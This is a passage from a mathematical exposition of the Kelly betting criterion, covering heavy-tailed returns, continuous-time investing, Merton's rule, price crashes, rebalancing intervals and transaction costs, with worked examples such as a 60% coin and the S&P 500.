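Hakobyan and Lototsky replace the Cauchy variable with one from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has thinner tails. The mean return falls from infinity to 2, but the best stake rises only slightly, to about 0.53. The variance is still infinite, so dividing the mean by the variance would give a stake of zero.

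On the coin, a smaller stake always gives a higher ratio of growth to standard deviation, but this can fail when gains are heavy-tailed. In the squared-Cauchy bet, the ratio is 0.38 at the Kelly fraction and peaks at 0.41 with a stake of about 25%, where growth is 0.62. Below 25%, a smaller stake lowers the ratio, because nearly all the remaining growth comes from rare, huge wins.

Gains can be so extreme that E|ln(1 + f r)| is infinite, and the law of large numbers then no longer provides a finite growth rate. Hakobyan and Lototsky cite a theorem by Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins which implies that dividing log wealth by some other sequence of fixed numbers, instead of by the number of bets, never makes it settle at a non-zero constant. If r is at least −1, every stake strictly between 0 and 1 has an infinite growth rate, so comparing growth rates doesn't identify the best stake.

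When expected log growth is infinite, the first-order condition E[r/(1 + f r)] = 0 can still identify the best fixed fraction f to stake. For any f strictly between 0 and 1, r/(1 + f r) lies between −1/(1 − f) and 1/f, so its expected value is finite. Suppose, for example, that ln(1 + r) has a Cauchy distribution. By symmetry, the condition holds at f = 1/2. If one bettor stakes half and a rival stakes another such fraction, each bet changes the ratio of their wealth by a bounded factor. The ordinary law of large numbers therefore applies to the logarithm of that ratio, and the bettor who stakes half pulls ahead.

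Karatzas and Kardaras develop this idea for general markets in *The Numéraire Portfolio in Semimartingale Financial Models* (2008). They look for a strategy such that the ratio of any other strategy's wealth to its own is never expected to rise, and they do not need expected log wealth to be finite. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (2024) applies the same principle to measuring statistical evidence, and shows that the best choice is unique even when its expected logarithm is infinite.

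An infinite expected loss of log wealth is a more serious problem. Hsieh and colleagues construct a bet in which, at a particular stake, a loss leaves the bettor with a fraction e^(−k) of their wealth, with probability proportional to 1/k² for k = 1, 2, 3, .... The growth rate is minus infinity even though no single loss takes all of the bettor's wealth.

A milder failure occurs when the growth rate is finite but the log-variance is infinite. Wealth still grows at the expected rate in the long run, but the swings in log wealth grow faster than √n and are no longer approximately normal, so the earlier estimates of the chance of being behind after n bets don't apply.

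### Odds that change from bet to bet

Staking each bet's own Kelly fraction works only if the bettor knows the odds in advance. Sometimes the bettor must choose a stake before learning them.

*Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) shows that when the winning probability varies randomly from bet to bet and the bettor can't see it, the best stake comes from using the average probability in the ordinary formula. This is because the growth rate for any given stake is linear in p. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 50% or 70% on each toss, a bettor who can't tell which should stake the same amount as on a 60% coin. A bettor who could tell would stake 40% on the 70% tosses and nothing on the others, and their wealth would grow at a rate of 0.0411, about twice as fast as that of the bettor who couldn't.

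Unseen changes in the payoff do matter. Pérez Marco (2014), in *Kelly Criterion for Variable Pay-Off*, mentions cash games in poker, and trades on a price rebound, as bets in which the player doesn't know in advance how much a win will pay. If a loss takes the whole stake and a win pays a random amount b, the best fraction solves

p E[b/(1 + bf)] = q/(1 − f)

Pérez Marco proves that the solution is smaller than the Kelly fraction for a constant payoff equal to the average of b. Each extra unit of payoff adds less to b/(1 + bf) than the one before, so varying b around its average lowers the left-hand side.

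The bet with returns of +2, +0.5 and −1, for example, wins 60% of the time with an average win of 1, the same as the 60% coin. Varying the size of the win lowers the best stake from 0.2 to 0.171 and the growth rate from 0.0201 to 0.0166. The same reasoning applies to losses of uncertain size. Adding any zero-average uncertainty to the payoffs of a favourable bet lowers the Kelly fraction, if that fraction was initially between 0 and 1.

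Knowing the payoff before betting would raise growth here by far more than the uncertainty lowers it. Suppose the chance of winning is 60% whichever payoff is on offer. The bettor would stake 40% when the payoff is 2, which is the case for a third of bets, and nothing when it is 0.5, since that bet loses on average. Growth would then be 0.0494, about three times the growth from a constant stake of 17.1%.

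## From many small bets to continuous trading

Dividing a bet's mean return by its variance is a much more accurate rule for sizing bets when the risk is spread over many small ones. Investing in shares is often close to this, because prices mostly move in small steps and investors can adjust their holdings after each one. With infinitely many steps, the rule becomes exact, as do most of the small-edge approximations used for the coin.

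### Splitting one bet into many

Take a bet that lasts one period, such as a year, and has mean return m and variance s². Thorp and Lototsky and Pollok replace it with n smaller independent bets, each equally likely to return

m/n + s/√n or m/n − s/√n

These sizes keep the total mean and variance the same. Each small bet has mean m/n, so the n means add up to m. Variances of independent bets add, and each small bet has variance s²/n, so the total is s². If the noise in each bet were s/n instead of s/√n, the total variance would be only s²/n, and the effect of luck would shrink to zero as n grew.

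Over short periods, the standard deviation of returns is much larger than the mean. A share index with a mean return of 11% a year and a standard deviation of 15% has a mean return of about 0.04% per trading day and a daily standard deviation of about 0.94%.

A bettor who stakes a fraction f on each small bet adds ln(1 + x) to log wealth each time, where x = f(m/n ± s/√n). For small x,

ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …

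The expected log growth over the whole period is n times the expected value of this series, taken term by term:

- The average of x is fm/n, so n bets contribute fm.
- The average of x² is f²(s²/n + m²/n²). After multiplying by −n/2, this contributes −f²s²/2 − f²m²/(2n), and the part containing m² vanishes as n grows.
- The averages of x³, x⁴ and higher powers are of order 1/n² or smaller, so even n of them add up to almost nothing.

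The growth rate per period is therefore

g(f) = fm − f²s²/2

The term −f²s²/2 is the loss due to compounding. If we ignore the tiny mean, an up-move and a down-move together multiply wealth by 1 − f²s²/n. The n/2 or so such pairs together multiply wealth by roughly e^(−f²s²/2). Smaller steps reduce the loss from each pair but increase the number of pairs in the same proportion, so the total loss stays about the same.

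The random part of log growth is fs/√n times the number of up-moves minus the number of down-moves. By the central limit theorem, it approaches a normal variable with mean zero and variance f²s². Lototsky and Pollok prove that the whole path of wealth converges, not just its value at the end. In the limit,

ln W_t = ln W_0 + (fm − f²s²/2) t + f s B_t

Here t is time in periods and B_t is Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Its change over any interval is normally distributed, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the interval, and is independent of earlier changes. Wealth that follows this equation is a geometric Brownian motion. In this setting m is called the drift and s the volatility.

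Thorp notes that any bounded return with the same mean and variance leads to the same limit, so skewness, which mattered so much for single bets, has no effect in the limit. This result requires every step to shrink as the number of steps n grows, which rules out crashes. Aurell and colleagues stress that when the number of steps is finite, the limiting distribution fits typical outcomes well but not rare, very large ones.

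### The Kelly fraction in continuous time

The growth rate is now an exact parabola in f. Its slope, m − fs², is zero at

f* = m/s²

where the growth rate is

g(f*) = m²/(2s²)

Growth falls to zero at exactly twice the Kelly fraction, and staking c times the Kelly fraction gives exactly 2c − c² of the maximum growth. For c below 2, the chance of ever falling to a share a of starting wealth is exactly a^(2/c − 1), because wealth that moves continuously can't jump past that level. A full Kelly bettor therefore has a 50% chance of losing half their starting money at some point. Hakobyan and Lototsky also give the exact distribution of the time needed to reach a goal. Its mean and variance match the expressions that were only approximate for the coin.

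So far, money outside the bet has earned nothing. If it earns interest at a rate i, and the bettor can borrow at the same rate, the share 1 − f contributes (1 − f)i to growth, and the formulas become

g(f) = i + f(m − i) − f²s²/2

f* = (m − i)/s²

g(f*) = i + (m − i)²/(2s²)

The maximum growth in excess of interest is half the square of the investment's Sharpe ratio, (m − i)/s. Two investments with the same Sharpe ratio offer the same maximum growth, even if one is much more volatile, because the investor can hold more of the less volatile one.

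An investor who borrows (f above 1) or sells short (f below zero) cannot go bankrupt in this model, because they continuously reduce the position as losses build up.

The drift m is easily confused with the growth rate of the share price. The price grows at b = m − s²/2, the rate for someone who holds only the share (f = 1). Without interest, the Kelly fraction is b/s² + 1/2, so the best stake in a share with no long-run growth is one half, as it was for the bet that doubles or halves the stake. If an investor keeps half their wealth in such a share, their wealth grows at s²/8, or 0.5% a year if volatility is 20%. In numerical experiments with s = 1 and only ten steps per period, Lototsky and Pollok found that the formula b/s² + 1/2 gave nearly the exact best stake.

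### Why the 60% coin gives 0.208

The exact Kelly fraction for n small bets comes from the formula for a bet that wins b or loses a, (pb − qa)/(ab), with p = q = 1/2, b = s/√n + m/n and a = s/√n − m/n. The edge is m/n and the product ab is s²/n − m²/n², so

f*_n = m/(s² − m²/n)

This approaches m/s² as n grows, as it should.

The 60% coin has a mean return of 0.2 and a variance of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The limiting fraction is the mean divided by the variance, 0.2/0.96, or about 0.208. The Kelly fraction for the coin itself is 0.2, because it divides the mean by the squared return, which is always 1 and equals the variance plus the square of the mean (0.96 + 0.04).

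Suppose we split the coin into n identical, smaller even-money coins, with their bias chosen to keep the total mean m and variance s² unchanged. The Kelly fraction is then m/(s² + m²/n). The variances of the small bets still add up to 0.96, but the squares of their means add up to 0.04/n instead of 0.04.

| Number of bets | Equal chances, unequal payoffs | Even-money coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2174 | 0.2000 |
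| 2 | 0.2128 | 0.2041 |
| 10 | 0.2092 | 0.2075 |
| 100 | 0.2084 | 0.2082 |
| Limit | 0.2083 | 0.2083 |

Lototsky and Pollok compare the coin with the limit and remark that frequent betting can lead to a more aggressive strategy. The table shows that the best stake rises when the bet being split is a coin toss, but falls when it is a bet with equal chances and unequal payoffs. A single bet of the second kind returns +1.18 or −0.78, and its best stake is larger than the coin's because its worst loss is smaller.

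### A share index, with and without borrowing

Thorp applies the formula to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using rough historical estimates of 11% for the drift, 15% for the volatility and 6% for interest. The Kelly fraction is

f* = (0.11 − 0.06)/0.15² = 2.22

An investor with $100 should borrow $122 and hold $222 of shares. The growth rate is then 0.06 + 0.05²/(2 × 0.0225) = 0.116 a year, compared with 0.099 if the investor puts the $100 into shares and borrows nothing.

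Keeping the fraction constant requires rebalancing. If shares rise by 1%, the investor's wealth rises to $102.22 and the shares are worth $224.44. The target is now 2.22 times $102.22, or $227.16, so the investor borrows another $2.72 to buy more. If shares fall by 1% instead, the investor sells $2.72 worth. An investor with less than all their wealth in shares sells after a rise and buys after a fall.

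Aurell and colleagues give an exact formula for the fraction of wealth to invest when a price has two possible moves and there is a riskless interest rate. With Thorp's estimates, the fraction is 2.65 for one move a year, 2.25 for monthly moves and 2.22 for daily moves. Daily trading is close to the continuous limit, as long as no daily move is unusually large.

Borrowers usually pay more than the riskless rate. The table shows growth at loan rates of 6% and 8%. Thorp considered 8% reasonable for many investors. The second column is the standard deviation of one year's log growth, fs.

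| Fraction in shares | Standard deviation | Growth, loans at 6% | Growth, loans at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 0.150 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 1.33 | 0.200 | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| 2.22 | 0.333 | 11.6% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.450 | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| 4.44 | 0.667 | 6.0% | −0.9% |

When loans cost 8%, the best fraction is only 1.33, which raises growth by about 0.1 percentage points compared with not borrowing. At 8.75% or more, borrowing is not worthwhile. Even when loans are cheap, borrowing makes the investor wait longer for a probable profit. Thorp calculates that the chance of being ahead reaches 84% after 8.3 years at a fraction of 2.22, compared with 2.3 years without borrowing.

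Taxes can raise the Kelly fraction. If the government takes a share T of every gain and refunds the same share of every loss, the tax multiplies the average excess return by 1 − T and the variance by (1 − T)², so the Kelly fraction rises to (m − i)/(s²(1 − T)). At a tax rate of 45%, it rises from 2.22 to about 4. Thorp thought this much borrowing unwise in practice, and lending rules usually forbid it.

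In *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment*, Brockwell used the prices of an S&P 500 fund from 2002 to early 2023 to test the effect of borrowing. The test assumed interest-free loans and allowed for tax by lowering the drift from 10.2% to 8.2%, but kept volatility at 20%. The Kelly fraction was therefore about 2. The predicted growth at fraction f is 0.082f − 0.02f².

| Fraction in shares | Predicted growth | Simulated growth | Largest fall from a peak |
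|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 56% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 85% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 6.3% | 96% |

The close match suggests that the parabola describes daily trading well, even over a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis. It doesn't show that anyone could have chosen the right fraction in 2002, because the drift and volatility came from the same prices. Tripling exposure tripled an investor's daily gains and losses, but their wealth grew hardly any faster than it would have without borrowing.

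Brockwell also uses the formulas in reverse, to estimate how aggressively a fund invests. If an investor stakes a share c of the Kelly fraction and the interest rate is zero, the mean g and variance v of the log return satisfy c = v/(g + v/2). Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund had an average log return of 0.49 a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with a standard deviation of 0.187. This gives c of about 0.07, so the fund appears to have staked only about 7% of the Kelly fraction. The estimate assumes that the fund held a constant fraction of its best portfolio.

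### Merton's rule

Power utility, W^h / h, is especially simple in continuous time. Since log wealth is normal, the expected utility of wealth at time T is

(W_0^h / h) exp{hT [i + f(m − i) − (1 − h) f²s²/2]}

The expression in square brackets is the guaranteed growth rate that the investor would value as much as the risky investment. It differs from g(f) only in that the factor 1 − h multiplies the variance cost. The best fraction is

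f = (m − i)/((1 − h)s²) = f*/(1 − h)

A person with power utility therefore holds a fixed multiple of the Kelly fraction, whatever the drift, volatility or interest rate. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) states the same relationship in reverse, with a share c of the Kelly fraction being optimal for h = 1 − 1/c. Half Kelly is thus optimal for the utility −1/W. When the interest rate is zero, Hakobyan and Lototsky's rule of maximising growth minus γ times the log-variance is equivalent to power utility with h = −2γ.

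The best fraction for a square-root investor (h = 1/2) is exactly double Kelly, at which typical wealth grows no faster than cash. On the 60% coin, the square-root bettor's stake was just below the zero-growth fraction, and in continuous time the two are equal. Only investors with h at or below zero need a constraint to make them exceed the Kelly fraction. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* wrongly asserts this of all rational investors.

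The fraction f*/(1 − h) is usually called Merton's rule. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, derived it for a more realistic investor, who also spends part of their wealth over time and values spending by a power utility. This investor holds this same fraction of their wealth in shares, regardless of age, wealth or spending. With logarithmic utility, the best rate of spending also doesn't depend on how good the investments are.

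*An elementary approach to the Merton problem* (Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome, 2020) explains why constant proportions are a natural guess. Doubling the investor's wealth doubles the spending each plan allows and multiplies every plan's utility by the same factor, so the ranking of plans stays the same. The paper calculates the value of investing and spending constant shares of wealth, then chooses the best pair of shares. Proving that no strategy with varying shares does better is harder. Many earlier proofs excluded some strategies or some values of h, but this paper's proof covers every case in which the problem has a solution.

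If h is positive and the investor is patient enough, there is no best plan, because postponing spending raises expected utility without limit. With Thorp's estimates for the S&P 500, a square-root investor has a best plan only if they discount the utility of future spending by more than about 8.6% a year.

### When drift and volatility change

Real drift and volatility are not constant. Hakobyan and Lototsky let both vary randomly over time, while the investor keeps f fixed and earns no interest. If m_u and v_u are the drift and variance at time u, then the log growth of wealth up to time t is

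f × (total of m_u) − (f²/2) × (total of v_u) + noise

where each total is an integral over time. Dividing by t turns the totals into averages, and the noise divided by t tends to zero. If the averages settle at m and s², the growth rate is again fm − f²s²/2, and the best constant fraction is m/s². The order and speed of the changes have no effect on either.

When volatility varies over time, the best constant fraction depends on the average variance, not the average volatility. If a share spends half its time at a volatility of 10% and half at 30%, its average variance is 0.05, which corresponds to a constant volatility of 22.4%. With a drift of 8%, the best constant fraction is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6. Using the average volatility of 20% would give 2.

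The way drift and volatility change does affect the spread of results. In one of Hakobyan and Lototsky's examples, known as the Heston model, variance wanders randomly but keeps returning towards its average s². The parameter κ measures how quickly it returns and β how much it wanders, while ρ is the correlation between random changes in variance and in the share price. Over a long period, the log-variance per unit of time is

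f²s² [1 + f²β²/(4κ²) − ρfβ/κ]

Hakobyan and Lototsky print the last term with an extra factor of 2. The factor must be a mistake, because it would make the variance negative for some values and disagrees with their own derivation.

Suppose the drift is 8%, the average variance is 0.04, κ = 2 and β = 0.4, so the Kelly fraction is 2 and the growth rate is 0.08 a year. With constant volatility, the log-variance would be 0.16. If ρ = −0.7, meaning that volatility tends to rise when prices fall, the bracket equals 1.32 and the log-variance is 0.21. Falling prices reduce wealth directly, and the higher variance that comes with them also lowers compound growth. After 25 years, the chance of being behind is about 19% instead of 16%, although the growth rate and the Kelly fraction are unchanged.

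A drift that varies randomly over time can also widen the spread. If the changes in drift are unrelated to the noise in prices, they always widen the spread, and they widen it most when the drift is slow to return to its average.

Hakobyan and Lototsky's last example has the opposite effect on risk. A share price S is pulled towards a level M, with a drift of a(M − S) and constant volatility s. Provided 2aM > s², the price keeps fluctuating within a stable range instead of growing or collapsing. With a starting price of 1, the log growth of wealth is

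f ln S_t + ½ s² f(1 − f) t

The first term stays within a stable range, so long-run growth comes entirely from the second, which is largest at f = 1/2. This is the best constant fraction for any a, M and s. A price with no long-run growth must have an average drift of s²/2, and the best fraction is this drift divided by s², which is one half.

The growth rate is s²/8, the same as for an ordinary share with no long-run growth, but the risk is very different. With the ordinary share, deviations from the trend in log wealth grow with the square root of time. Here they stop growing, because wealth depends only on the current price and the time elapsed, not on the path the price took.

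An investor who knows the model can do much better than holding a constant half. The share has a positive drift when its price S is below M, and the best fraction to hold at any moment is a(M − S)/s². If the investor can borrow and sell short to follow this changing fraction, their wealth grows at a rate of aM/4, which is 2aM/s² times the growth from a constant half. For example, if volatility is 30% and aM is 0.18, growth rises from 1.1% to 4.5% a year.

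## Price jumps and pauses between trades

In the continuous model, an investor who borrows to buy shares never goes bankrupt, because they keep selling as losses build up. This works only if the price moves smoothly and the investor can trade constantly at no cost. Real prices sometimes jump, and most investors adjust their holdings only occasionally because trading costs money. Both problems are worst for investors who borrow.

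### Drift, noise and jumps

A Lévy process is a random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and, for intervals of equal length, have the same distribution. Every such path is the sum of a steady drift, Brownian noise and jumps. Lototsky and Pollok interpret the drift of a share as the investor's edge, the noise and small jumps as everyday fluctuations, and the large jumps as sudden changes in price.

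Suppose that jumps arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and that each changes the share price by a proportion x. Between jumps, the price has drift m and volatility s. A jump works like a single bet, multiplying the wealth of someone with a fraction f in shares by 1 + fx. After t years and N jumps,

ln W_t = ln W_0 + (fm − f²s²/2) t + f s B_t + ln(1 + f x_1) + … + ln(1 + f x_N)

Dividing by t makes the noise negligible in the long run, and the number of jumps per year settles at λ. The growth rate is therefore

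g(f) = fm − f²s²/2 + λ E[ln(1 + f x)]

The first two terms, the gain from drift and the loss from compounding, are the same as for smooth prices. The third is the jump rate times the average effect of one jump on log wealth. This term still contains a logarithm because trading more often shrinks the ordinary price moves between trades but not the jumps.

The Kelly fraction solves

m − fs² + λ E[x/(1 + f x)] = 0

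Without jumps, this gives the smooth-price formula m/s². With jumps alone, it is the equation for a bet with any number of payoffs.

Some Lévy processes have infinitely many tiny jumps in every interval, but the expected number above any given size is finite (Aït-Sahalia, Cacho-Diaz and Hurd, 2009, *Portfolio choice with jumps*). For these processes, an integral over jump sizes replaces the last term of the growth rate. Lototsky and Pollok also argue that the growth rate can be a fixed number only if returns have independent increments, apart from small corrections. That seems too strong, because the Heston model has a fixed growth rate without independent increments.

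### A crash once in fifty years

In this example, a share has a drift of 8% a year between jumps and a volatility of 20%. A crash halves its price about once every 50 years, so λ = 0.02 and x = −0.5. Loans are free and cash earns nothing.

An investor who ignores the crash calculates a Kelly fraction of 0.08/0.04 = 2. With $100 of their own, they borrow another $100 and buy $200 of shares. A crash cuts the shares' value to $100, all of which they owe to the lender. If the price halved smoothly over a year instead, they would sell on the way down and finish with about $24.

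Including the crash, the growth rate is

g(f) = 0.08f − 0.02f² + 0.02 ln(1 − 0.5f)

Setting its slope to zero gives f² − 4f + 3.5 = 0, whose solution below 2 is f* = 2 − √0.5, or about 1.29.

Matching only the mean and variance gives a larger fraction. Crashes lower the mean return by 0.02 × 0.5, to 0.07, and raise the variance by 0.02 × 0.25, to 0.045. The fraction is the ratio of the mean to the variance, about 1.56.

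| Fraction in shares | Growth if crashes never happened | Growth with crashes | Wealth left after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 4.6% | 50% |
| 1.29 | 7.0% | 4.9% | 35% |
| 1.56 | 7.6% | 4.6% | 22% |
| 1.9 | 8.0% | 2.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | minus infinity | 0% |

Borrowing up to the mean-variance fraction of 1.56 gives about the same growth as not borrowing, but a much larger loss in a crash. A crash at that fraction reduces log wealth by 1.50, while the mean-variance approximation gives only 1.08. If the share had the same overall mean and variance but its jumps were 50% gains, the Kelly fraction would be 1.64, slightly above the mean-variance fraction.

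Even much rarer crashes matter. For a crash rate λ, the Kelly fraction in this example is 2 − 5√λ, as long as this is positive. With one crash every 1,000 years on average, it is 1.84. The shortcut gives 1.98, and a crash at that fraction would leave the investor with about 1% of their wealth. A share's price history may not reveal the danger, since even with one crash every 50 years on average, a 20-year record has a 67% chance of containing none.

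Jumps also break the rule that a person with power utility holds a fixed multiple of the Kelly fraction. Under the more general condition in Aït-Sahalia and colleagues, a person with utility −1/W should hold 70% of their wealth in this share, which is 54% of the Kelly fraction rather than the 50% the rule gives.

### The largest possible loss

As with a single bet, the worst possible loss limits the fraction f, however unlikely that loss is. If a share can lose 80% of its value in one jump, f must stay below 1.25. *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) states more generally that growth is minus infinity at any f for which a loss greater than 1/f is possible.

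Upward jumps limit short sellers in the same way. *State-dependent utility maximization in Lévy markets* (2009) shows that only the extreme jump sizes determine which fractions an investor can hold without risking ruin. If downward jumps can come arbitrarily close to a total loss and upward jumps can be arbitrarily large, the fraction must lie between 0 and 1, so the investor can neither borrow nor sell short.

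### Letting a stake ride

An investor who trades at intervals can lose a lot between trades even if the price never jumps. The simplest case is a bettor on the 60% coin who has to let each stake and its winnings ride for two tosses. Two wins quadruple the amount staked, and any other result loses it. The return is therefore +3 with probability 0.36 and −1 with probability 0.64, and the Kelly fraction is

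f* = 0.36 − 0.64/3 ≈ 0.147

Growth over the two tosses is 0.36 ln 1.44 + 0.64 ln 0.853 = 0.0298, or 0.0149 per toss. Betting afresh on every toss gives 0.0201, so waiting reduces growth by about a quarter.

The bettor never stakes the ideal 20% of wealth on the second toss. The stake is 25.6% of wealth after a win, because the money is left riding, and zero after a loss, when the bettor misses a favourable bet. These missed bets account for about three quarters of the lost growth.

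Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2018), in *At What Frequency Should the Kelly Bettor Bet?*, solve the problem for any number of tosses n between decisions. The best fraction is

f*_n = (2ⁿpⁿ − 1)/(2ⁿ − 1)

The last column of the table shows growth when the bettor pays a charge of 10% of the stake on each new bet and chooses the best fraction for that charge.

| Tosses between decisions | Best fraction, no charge | Growth per toss, no charge | Growth per toss, 10% charge |
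|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.0201 | 0.0051 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.0149 | 0.0086 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.0107 | 0.0076 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.0051 | 0.0042 |

With the charge, waiting two tosses is best. Hsieh and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their printed formula for growth with the charge omits the division by n. Used as printed, the formula would wrongly make waiting three tosses appear better than waiting two.

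### When waiting loses nothing

For some bets, infrequent betting does just as well. Hsieh and colleagues proved that this happens if the bettor cannot borrow and

E[1/(1 + r)] ≤ 1

They call such a bet "sufficiently attractive". A bet that gains or loses the same proportion a of the stake qualifies when its chance of winning is at least (1 + a)/2. If it gains or loses 10% of the stake, it needs at least a 55% chance of winning. An ordinary coin-toss bet, which can lose the whole stake, would have to win every time.

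For a single bet, the condition is the same as the earlier test for staking everything, because the slope of the growth curve at f = 1 is 1 − E[1/(1 + r)]. For a stake that rides over n bets, the slope at any fraction from 0 to 1 is at least (1 − (E[1/(1 + r)])ⁿ)/n. Under the condition, this bound is never negative, so the bettor should stake everything. Log growth per bet is then E[ln(1 + r)], however long the money rides.

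A bettor who wants all their wealth in the bet has nothing to rebalance, so they lose nothing by waiting. A bettor who can borrow may still gain from frequent betting. For example, if a bet gains or loses 10% of the stake with a 60% chance of winning, staking all current wealth gives growth of 0.0150 per bet, but borrowing to stake twice current wealth each time gives 0.0201.

The 2018 paper left open whether the condition is also necessary. Hsieh proved in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Frequency-Based Kelly Optimal Portfolio* (2020) that putting everything in one asset is optimal only if the corresponding inequality holds against every other available asset. When the alternative is cash, this inequality is the 2018 condition. If that condition fails for a favourable bet, the best fraction is between 0 and 1, and each gain or loss moves the holding away from it. Because the growth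 curve has only one peak, leaving the holding at any other fraction must lower growth.

### Borrowing between trading dates

Fixed trading dates put a strict limit on borrowing if the price contains Brownian noise. Such a price could fall almost to zero or rise to any level before the next trade, however short the interval. *Power Utility Maximization in Exponential Lévy Models* (Temme, 2011) shows that the fraction of wealth invested must therefore lie between 0 and 1. As the interval shrinks, the best fraction approaches the continuous-time answer only if that answer is in this range. If the continuous-time answer is above 1, the investor should hold a fraction of exactly 1.

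This result matters little in practice for daily trading. With Thorp's estimates for the S&P 500, the continuous-time fraction is 2.22, and a one-day fall of about 45% would wipe out the investor. In the smooth-price model, a fall that large is more than 60 standard deviations below the mean daily return. The strict limit comes from a probability so small that almost any other danger would matter more, including a crash the model leaves out.

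*Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* proposes a looser limit, which allows bankruptcy in only a small, chosen proportion of periods. The permitted borrowing falls as the interval between trades gets longer. For Brownian noise, quadrupling the interval halves the largest permitted fraction. For a heavier-tailed process with a tail index of 1.5 (Brownian noise has an index of 2), the same change cuts the fraction to about 40% of its previous value. This rule may be sensible for a limited period, but the long-run growth rate is still minus infinity if ruinous losses remain possible.

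### Trading costs and the no-trade range

Continuous rebalancing is impossible once trading costs money. If an investor rebalances n times a year, the average trade shrinks like 1/√n, so the total amount traded grows like √n. Gerhold, Muhle-Karbe and Schachermayer note in *The dual optimizer for the growth-optimal portfolio under transaction costs* (2010) that trading continuously to hold a constant fraction of wealth in the risky asset would cause immediate bankruptcy. Michael Taksar, Michael Klass and David Assaf solved the growth problem with proportional costs in 1988. In their solution, the investor does nothing while the fraction stays within a fixed range, and otherwise trades just enough to keep it there.

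Gerhold, Guasoni and colleagues (2011), in *Transaction Costs, Trading Volume, and the Liquidity Premium*, give the width of this range. Let ε be the spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices as a share of the buying price. For a growth-maximising investor and a small spread, the range runs from about f* − w to f* + w, where

w = [¾ f*²(1 − f*)² ε]^(1/3)

The lower edge uses the buying price to value the shares, and the upper edge uses the selling price.

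A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. In continuous time, holding a fraction that is d away from f* lowers growth by s²d²/2. If the fraction spends equal time in every part of the range, the average loss is s²w²/6. A price change of x moves the fraction by about f*(1 − f*)x, and the fraction reaches an edge more often when the range is narrower, so trading costs come to about εf*²(1 − f*)²s²/(4w) a year. Minimising the sum of the two losses gives exactly the w above. The total loss of growth is then s²w²/2, and trading costs account for two thirds of it.

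For a share with a drift of 2%, a volatility of 20% and a spread of 1%, the Kelly fraction is 0.5 and the no-trade range runs from about 42% to 58% of wealth held in the share. An investor who starts in the middle should wait for the price to rise by about 37% or fall by about 27% before trading. Even with a spread of 0.1%, the range runs from 46% to 54%.

With the 1% spread, following this rule lowers growth by only 0.012 percentage points from its maximum of 0.5% a year. Rebalancing to exactly 50% every day would lower it by about 0.32 points, nearly two thirds of the maximum. By the same kind of approximation, the best fixed schedule is to rebalance roughly every two and a half years, which lowers growth by 0.019 points. It does worse than the range because some scheduled trades happen when the fraction has barely moved.

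Other frictions change the rule. *Growth-optimal portfolios under transaction costs* (2007) includes a fixed fee as well as a proportional one. The investor then trades only when the portfolio enters a certain set of states, and both that set and the new position can depend on total wealth. *Unified Asymptotics For Investment Under Illiquidity* (2024) confirms the cube-root rule when costs are the only friction, but finds no equally simple rule for every case when trading opportunities also come at random dates.

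At f* = 1, price changes don't move the fraction, and the range shrinks to a point. Above 1, both the range and the loss of growth increase quickly. With f* = 2 and the same volatility and 1% spread, the range runs from about 1.69 to 2.31, and the loss of growth is 0.19 percentage points a year, 16 times the loss at f* = 0.5. A falling price raises a borrower's fraction towards the upper edge, where a sudden further drop of 43% would wipe out all their wealth. The formula assumes that prices never jump, so a borrower who fears a crash should set a lower maximum.

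## When the number of bets is random

An investor who can trade only when a buyer appears doesn't know how many trades they will make in a year. A gambler may not know how long a game will last, because the casino may close the table or the gambler may go home after a win. If the number of bets is independent of the stakes and the results, the Kelly fraction is still the best stake for growth, but final wealth becomes harder to predict.

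### A count that ignores the results

Let N be the number of bets, with a finite mean, and suppose it is independent of the results. If N turns out to be n, expected log growth is n g(f). Averaging over the possible values of N gives

E[ln(W_N / W_0)] = E[N] g(f)

Since E[N] does not depend on f, the Kelly fraction maximises expected log wealth whatever the distribution of N.

Bettors with power utility can also bet the same fraction as they would if the number of bets were fixed. When the number is random, E[M(f)^N] replaces M(f)^n in their expected utility, where M(f) = E[(1 + f r)^h]. The best fraction maximizes M(f) when h is positive and minimizes it when h is negative, whatever the distribution of N.

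This requires expected utility to be finite. Suppose a game on the 60% coin has a 1% chance of ending after each bet, so that N has a geometric distribution with mean 100. For the square-root bettor, who stakes 38.5%, each further bet multiplies expected utility by 1.0198, while the chance of reaching that bet falls by 1%. Expected utility is therefore infinite at this fraction and at others near it, so it can't be used to rank them. It is finite for this bettor only if the mean number of bets is below about 51.

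To find the spread of log growth, note that for a given N it has mean N g(f) and variance N v(f). The total variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means:

Var[ln(W_N / W_0)] = E[N] v(f) + Var(N) g(f)²

The first term comes from randomness in the toss outcomes, and the second from randomness in the number of tosses. The table gives the standard deviation of log growth on the 60% coin for three distributions of the number of tosses, all with mean 100.

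| Number of bets | Standard deviation of N | Half Kelly (f = 0.1) | Full Kelly (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.99 |
| Poisson | 10 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| Geometric | 99.5 | 1.79 | 2.82 |

A Poisson count, which arises when bets turn up at random but at a steady average rate, makes almost no difference to the spread. A geometric count widens it considerably, especially at half Kelly, where the tosses contribute less. This effect is greater in longer games. If a geometric count averages 1,000 bets, the standard deviation of log growth at full Kelly is 21, exceeding the mean of 20, compared with 6.3 for exactly 1,000 bets.

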